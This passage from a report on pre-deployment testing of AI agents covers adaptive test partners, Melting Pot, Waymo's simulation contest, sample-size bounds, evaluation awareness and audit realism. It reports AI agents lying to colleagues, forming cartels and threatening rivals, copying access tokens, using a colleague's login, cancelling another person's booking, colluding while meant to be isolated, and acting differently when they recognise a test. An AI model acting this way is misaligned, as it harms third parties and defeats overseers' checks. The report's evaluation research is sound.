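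The practical reasons against relying on forecasts are persuasive for a new agent used by millions, but less so for narrow cases. Millard-Ball used a two-player game to predict a plausible response to automated cars before such cars were common, and Miller and colleagues' methods apply where people's responses are regular enough. Even a rough forecast can be useful if it helps a developer anticipate which of the agent's habits people are likely to test first. The argument about legitimacy is different because better forecasting doesn't answer it.

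Competition might also remove agents that treat others badly, but according to Trivedi and colleagues, it rewards cooperation only under certain conditions, such as when agents deal repeatedly with partners they can identify. A company can retrain an agent or release it under another name, so a bad reputation may not follow it.

### Test partners that adapt

The main technical proposal from Trivedi and colleagues is to test an agent before release with partners that learn from its behaviour and change their own. An ordinary test draws its situations from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that is the same for every agent. With partners that learn, the distribution $\mathcal{D}_\pi$ depends on the agent being tested. Adding more types of fixed partner would not achieve this. For example, KataGo's first defence against the ring attack would have passed a test with the original attacker, but it failed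 once that attacker resumed learning.

Adaptive partners could be simulated actors, red-teamers who learn between attempts, or people who return for several sessions. Trivedi and colleagues say all of them must adapt strategically rather than at random. Test designers must decide how deeply the partners reason about an agent that may be reasoning about them, and which long-run outcome the score should measure. They must also keep scores comparable across agents, which is difficult when each agent's behavior shapes the test it faces.

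It is also hard to make simulated people adapt at a realistic rate. A simulated pedestrian who learns within ten crossings that a car always stops may be a good model of a commuter who meets the same cars every morning, but a poor model of a tourist. To choose the learning rate, a developer needs records of how quickly real people changed their behaviour around similar cars, and the short experiments so far don't provide them.

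Beyond testing, Trivedi and colleagues want developers to design the rules under which agents interact, including reputation systems and bidding procedures, and to revise those rules as participants adapt. They also want evaluations to cover what happens to users' own skills and choices. The Norwegian trial is a practical model for evaluating skills, since its third phase assessed the doctors after the AI was removed.

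## How far can tests before deployment predict social behaviour after it?

Few tests yet use partners that adapt to the agent over time. Most use unfamiliar partners with fixed policies, which are easier to build and give every agent the same test. For example, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of small video-game worlds for testing agents with unfamiliar partners.

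### Familiar places, unfamiliar company

Melting Pot separates the physical setting, or substrate, from the background population, as the Concordia contest later did. Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like. The test keeps the substrate but adds background players that the agents have never met. The agents under test are the focal population, and their score is their average return:

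$$\bar R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}}\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here $m$ is the number of focal players and $R_i$ is the total reward of player $i$. Since the agents already know the physical environment, a low test score after good results in training suggests that the other players caused the drop.

In one scenario from *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), four newcomers join twelve strangers in a field of 348 red, green and blue berry plants. A newcomer gets 2 points for eating a red berry and 1 for any other, but the strangers keep planting green. This is a dilemma because berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability $5\times10^{-6}\,b$, where $b$ is the number of plants of its colour.

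When all the berries are unripe, about 0.20 berries ripen per step across a field with an even mix of colours, compared with about 0.61 if every plant is green. For a player who prefers red, the mixed field yields about 0.27 points per step and the green one about 0.61. The newcomers should therefore help to plant green, even though they prefer red.

Another scenario puts a few strangers into an established group. Seven players eat apples, which grow well only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning itself earns no reward. Four of the players are focal agents, and the other three are strangers who eat apples and never clean. A group that relies on one member to do all the cleaning is likely to fail, because that member may not be among the four.

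Neither selfish nor reward-sharing training worked in every game when Leibo and colleagues tested agents among strangers. They trained agents with three learning methods, along with versions that shared rewards, so that each agent learned to raise the whole group's score. In a group version of Stag Hunt, two of the reward-sharing versions did about as well in training as the ordinary ones but scored closer to random among strangers. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In a game set by a river, however, only reward-sharing agents did significantly better than random.

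The second version of Melting Pot has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The agents that Agapiou and colleagues trained scored close to random in several groups of substrates, including a cooking game based on Overcooked. In one cooking scenario, a player acting at random beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of skilled strangers. These agents are old and learned from pixels, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models, but the same protocol can test any kind of agent.

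The focal score doesn't measure how the agents treat everyone else, so Leibo and colleagues suggest also recording the background players' returns. Background players generally earned more alongside reward-sharing agents, even though those agents earned less for themselves on average. A company that looked only at its own agents' scores would have chosen agents that generally left other players with lower returns.

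Melting Pot's main limit is that its designers choose the strangers. A designer decides how a background player should behave, such as cleaning the river only when others do, then rewards that behaviour in training or links several trained behaviours with a short script. Players that don't turn out as intended are rejected. This makes the tests repeatable, but it also removes strangers whose behaviour would have surprised the designer. The scenarios also don't show how often each kind of stranger turns up in real life, so an average over all 250 is not a forecast of how an agent will do after deployment.

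### Traffic that can react

Developers of self-driving cars have recorded millions of real road users, so they can test new software without inventing any. They can replay a recording with the new software in control of the car, but the replayed drivers can't react to what it does. If the driver behind stopped 5 metres short of the recorded car and the new software stops 8 metres earlier, the replayed driver hits the car.

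Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replaying recorded traffic makes other drivers look far too aggressive. Simulated drivers that follow simple hand-written rules give way too readily. A self-driving car could fail a test with replayed traffic and pass one with rule-based traffic, and neither result would be a good guide to how it would drive on real streets.

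The challenge is a public contest to build simulated road users that react realistically. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Each simulated road user must observe the updated scene ten times a second.

Scoring is awkward because each recording shows only one of the many things that could have happened. The organisers therefore measure how probable the recorded future was according to the simulation. If a quarter of a car's simulated speeds fall in the same narrow range as its recorded speed at some moment, that moment has a likelihood of 0.25. For each measure, the score over $T$ moments is

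$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the likelihood at moment $t$. The original contest used nine measures, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. The final score is a weighted average in which the last two count double. Entrants gain by simulating a variety of futures, since 32 identical ones will usually miss what happened.

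In 2023, simulated road users that kept their speed and direction scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. An exact copy of the recorded future would have scored 0.722 rather than 1, because the method ignores the precise timing of events. Scores from different years are not directly comparable. For example, the 2025 version also checks whether vehicles run red lights, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page.

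The score measures how closely simulated drivers resemble recorded ones, which can differ from how well they drive. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a model that imitated 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, compared with 0.725 for self-play with a little human data and 0.68 for self-play alone. Yet the imitation model crashed more and completed fewer of its tasks. Hand-written rules can also score fairly well. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), the rule-based traffic simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the test, though the best learned models did better.

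The contest doesn't test whether the simulated people would respond realistically to a car that drives differently from the recorded one, which is a more serious gap for predicting how a new car will fare. Entrants simulate the self-driving car as well as everyone around it, and the organisers compare the result with what happened around the recorded car. Montali and colleagues suggest testing these responses with driving policies that entrants don't control.

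The contest also leaves out some of the hardest moments in traffic. Nothing can enter the scene after the simulation begins, so a dog can't run out from between parked cars. The recordings, like other driving logs, contain few near misses. Some entrants also discarded simulated futures that ended in a crash, which can hide crashes that the self-driving car caused.

### How many encounters are enough?

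Even perfectly realistic strangers would leave a problem of numbers. Suppose that an agent completes 300 independent encounters without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

An agent that completes 300 test encounters without a failure could still fail about once in 100 encounters, or 10,000 times in a million. Lowering that upper bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure.

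The bound applies only to the mix of partners in the test. In the invented shop from the start of this report, 95% of the training customers were clear and 5% were vague. A test with 300 customers in the same mix includes about 15 vague ones, and 15 encounters without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% among vague customers. If 40% of the real customers are vague, the shop's overall failure rate could be about 7%, even though the test found no failures.

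Rare partners may not appear in the test. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a certain type, the chance of meeting it at least once in 300 encounters is

$$1-0.999^{300}\approx 0.26$$

The developer therefore has a 74% chance of learning nothing about that type. In a million encounters after release, the agent will meet it about 1,000 times.

A developer who knows the type exists can test it deliberately, and 300 failure-free encounters with it would lower its bound to 1%. This takes far fewer tests than waiting for the type to turn up by chance. But a developer can't do this for a type nobody has thought of, and a simulator that draws only on a list of known types will never produce one.

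The upper bound also assumes that the results are independent. If a test consists of 30 tasks with ten runs each, and all the runs of a task tend to end the same way, the 300 results give little more information than 30 would, and the upper bound rises to nearly 10%. Conversations with one simulated customer have the same weakness, because the same model's tendencies affect all of them. More conversations with that simulator would not correct the mismatch with real people that Seshadri and colleagues found.

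### When the agent recognises a test

These calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption may fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Such a model may behave better than usual because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it thinks no real person will be harmed.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell tests from real use in about 750 records of models at work. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored higher than its predecessors.

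Li and colleagues also summarise measurements from 2025:

- Needham and colleagues found AUROC scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. They used different records, so the two sets of scores can't show a trend.
- Apollo Research ran tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed.
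- Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may never raise the question by itself. Li and colleagues therefore treat scores from direct questions as an upper limit on how often models recognise tests, provided that the models answer honestly, and unprompted remarks as a lower limit. The gap between the two can be very large. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), a long experiment with tool-using agents, one model mentioned a test or experiment in none of 35,095 pieces of reasoning, and another did so in 37 of 44,240.

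A model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish tests from real use based on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in all six models it examined, with AUROC scores above 0.7. This internal difference need not affect behaviour, but Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing the relevant internal signals changed safety-related behaviour, so it does in at least some models.

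### Do artificial people give the test away?

Models could be recognising tests by their simulated users and colleagues, but there is little direct evidence of this. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) describes an experiment that placed hints either in a user's message or in a tool's output. Models treated the exchange as a test in 2.7% of cases when the hint came from the user and 0.9% when it came from the tool. This fits the idea that odd behaviour looks more suspicious when it comes from a user, but suspicion was rare in both cases.

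*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a workplace in which personal AI agents assigned a team's work on the chat service Slack. Two employees had privately told friends that they wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed them, and one of the two had to work with him. When others asked for reasons, an agent could not at the same time be honest, keep the secret and get its user the assignment she wanted. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 107 gave false or misleading reasons.

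Taraz and colleagues report that the agents often mentioned that they were being tested, which makes the 107 hard to interpret. An agent might lie more readily to colleagues it believes are imaginary, or it might behave better because it is being tested and lie even more in a real office. The experiment also doesn't show whether the colleagues, the chat software or the neatness of the dilemma made the agents suspicious.

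In *PersonaForge* (2026), human judges who read 64 conversations could not reliably distinguish simulated users from real ones, and were right 51.6% of the time. But a language model may detect patterns that people miss, so a simulation that fools people won't necessarily fool the agent under test.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make audits more realistic. An audit is a common kind of safety test in which one language model plays the user and simulates the tools while another is tested. In earlier work they cite, models judged real conversations more realistic than audits in 95% of comparisons. Their method drafts several versions of each message or tool result, asks a copy of the tested model how to make them more lifelike, and uses the version that the copy finds most realistic.

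| Model under test | Audits judged more realistic than real use, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even the improved audits remained fairly easy to spot, since an audit that a model could not tell from real use would score 50%. The models also behaved differently in them. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the harm was obvious in the original audits, but it more often went along with them when they came up gradually in routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better, because the realistic audits no longer put it in the dramatic situations where it had taken drastic action. These changes show that blunt and subtle tests can each miss behaviour that the other finds. They do not show how the models behave when they think nobody is testing them, because the requests had changed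 too.

Another approach is to build tests from real sessions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took recordings of people working with coding agents, cut each one partway through, and had a language model play both the user and the tools from there. A judge then compared each result with other real sessions. It preferred the continued sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits written from scratch. In 900 continued sessions, the agents expressed uncertainty five times about whether the session was a test, and they never said outright that it was.

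Part of each continued session was genuine, which may have helped to hide flaws in the rest. The realism check also drew on only ten original sessions. Things other than the user sometimes made the agents suspicious. Kimi K3, for example, wondered about a locked file and an identifier that looked fake. The audits could still uncover misconduct towards others. In one scenario, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's login details were in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's details in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.

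Agents can also mistake the real world for a test. Taraz and colleagues cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, on agents that were acting on the real internet and dealing with real people but repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation. More realistic tests do not solve this problem. If tests become hard to tell from reality, an agent that behaves carelessly in what it takes for a test may behave just as carelessly with the public.

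### Testing agents in groups

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated and acted together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation uses this and two other incidents to argue that companies should test groups of agents as well as single ones.

Anderson, like Plaut, argues that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Agents can share tricks that none of them would have found alone. They can also take other agents' behaviour as a reason to do the same. A test of one agent might show that it is willing to break a rule, but not how far the rule-breaking would spread through a group. Copies of one model are especially likely to go wrong together, so Anderson recommends monitoring them with AI systems from a different model family.

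Companies publish their tests of new models in documents called system cards. Anderson finds very little in them about groups of agents. The only multi-agent tests he finds are Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests in the Claude Opus 5 card of what several agents can do together.

Even that one test revealed behaviour that might not have appeared in a test with honest customers and no competitors. After Anthropic trained Claude to do business tasks and resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without that material.

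System cards don't cover all of a company's testing. Anthropic separately published its experiments with agents that shared a program or a market, and companies may run other tests that they never publish. Anderson also acknowledges that the evidence from July is incomplete. The agents that joined in may already have been misbehaving, in which case the group made them more capable but not necessarily worse behaved. This possibility weakens the claim that groups corrupt their members, but increased capability alone is still a good reason to test agents in groups.

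### Learning from release, and who pays for it

Some failures will appear only when an agent deals with real people. Companies can find failures that tests miss by releasing the agent in stages, monitoring what it does, and collecting reports of incidents, but each method places some burden on those people.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Who may bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
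| Staged release | Failures with real partners, while the agent is still rare | Problems that need many users, many copies or a long time | Early users and the people their agents deal with |
| Monitoring | Unexpected actions that nobody has complained about | Harm spread across several agents, or outside the company's records | People whose private exchanges the company inspects |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed and traced to an agent | Unnoticed harm, and the number of encounters that went well | People who have already suffered the harm |

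The main benefit of a staged release is that it limits the harm an agent does while the company responds to a problem. Suppose an agent harms someone once in 10,000 encounters, and the company needs a week to respond after discovering this. During that week, the agent will harm fewer than one person on average if it has 1,000 encounters a day, but about 700 if it has a million.

Companies can be slow to discover a failure. If people report a fraction $d$ of the failures, the average number of failures up to and including the first report is $1/d$. When only one in 50 leads to a report, the failure affects about 50 people on average by the time the company hears of it, however rare the failure is. A smaller release gives the company more time but does not lower this number.

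The early stages also create a different social environment from the later ones. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that can't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. If they make up 1% of the traffic, both cars in a random encounter will be the company's once in 10,000 times. At 50%, both will be one time in four. A first stage without problems is therefore weak evidence that the cars won't block one another in narrow streets. It also ends before other drivers have had much time to learn the cars' habits.

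Monitoring can catch problems that nobody has complained about. Lim and Neo describe a case in which OpenAI, monitoring its own internal use, caught GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens, which work like passwords, to another machine so that it could restart a stalled job. The user had only asked it to keep the job running. Few testers would think to write that scenario. But the records are private, so outside researchers can't check them, and open-weight models that people run on their own computers may have no monitoring at all. Monitors that look at one agent at a time can also miss a harmful job that someone has divided into harmless-looking parts. Anderson describes a hacking group that got past Anthropic's safeguards this way.

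Incident reports can reveal cases that neither tests nor a company's monitors caught, but only if someone connects the harm to an agent. Taraz and colleagues describe a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. Without being asked to, the agent cancelled another member's reservation through a poorly secured booking system, and it could not undo the cancellation. That member had never agreed to deal with an agent and might easily have mistaken the cancellation for an ordinary booking error.

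A test that measured only whether the user got into the class would have counted this as a success. Staged release would have reduced the number of such cancellations but would not have helped that member. A rule requiring the agent to ask before changing anyone else's booking would have helped. Before release, a developer could have used a simulated gym to test whether the agent followed that rule.
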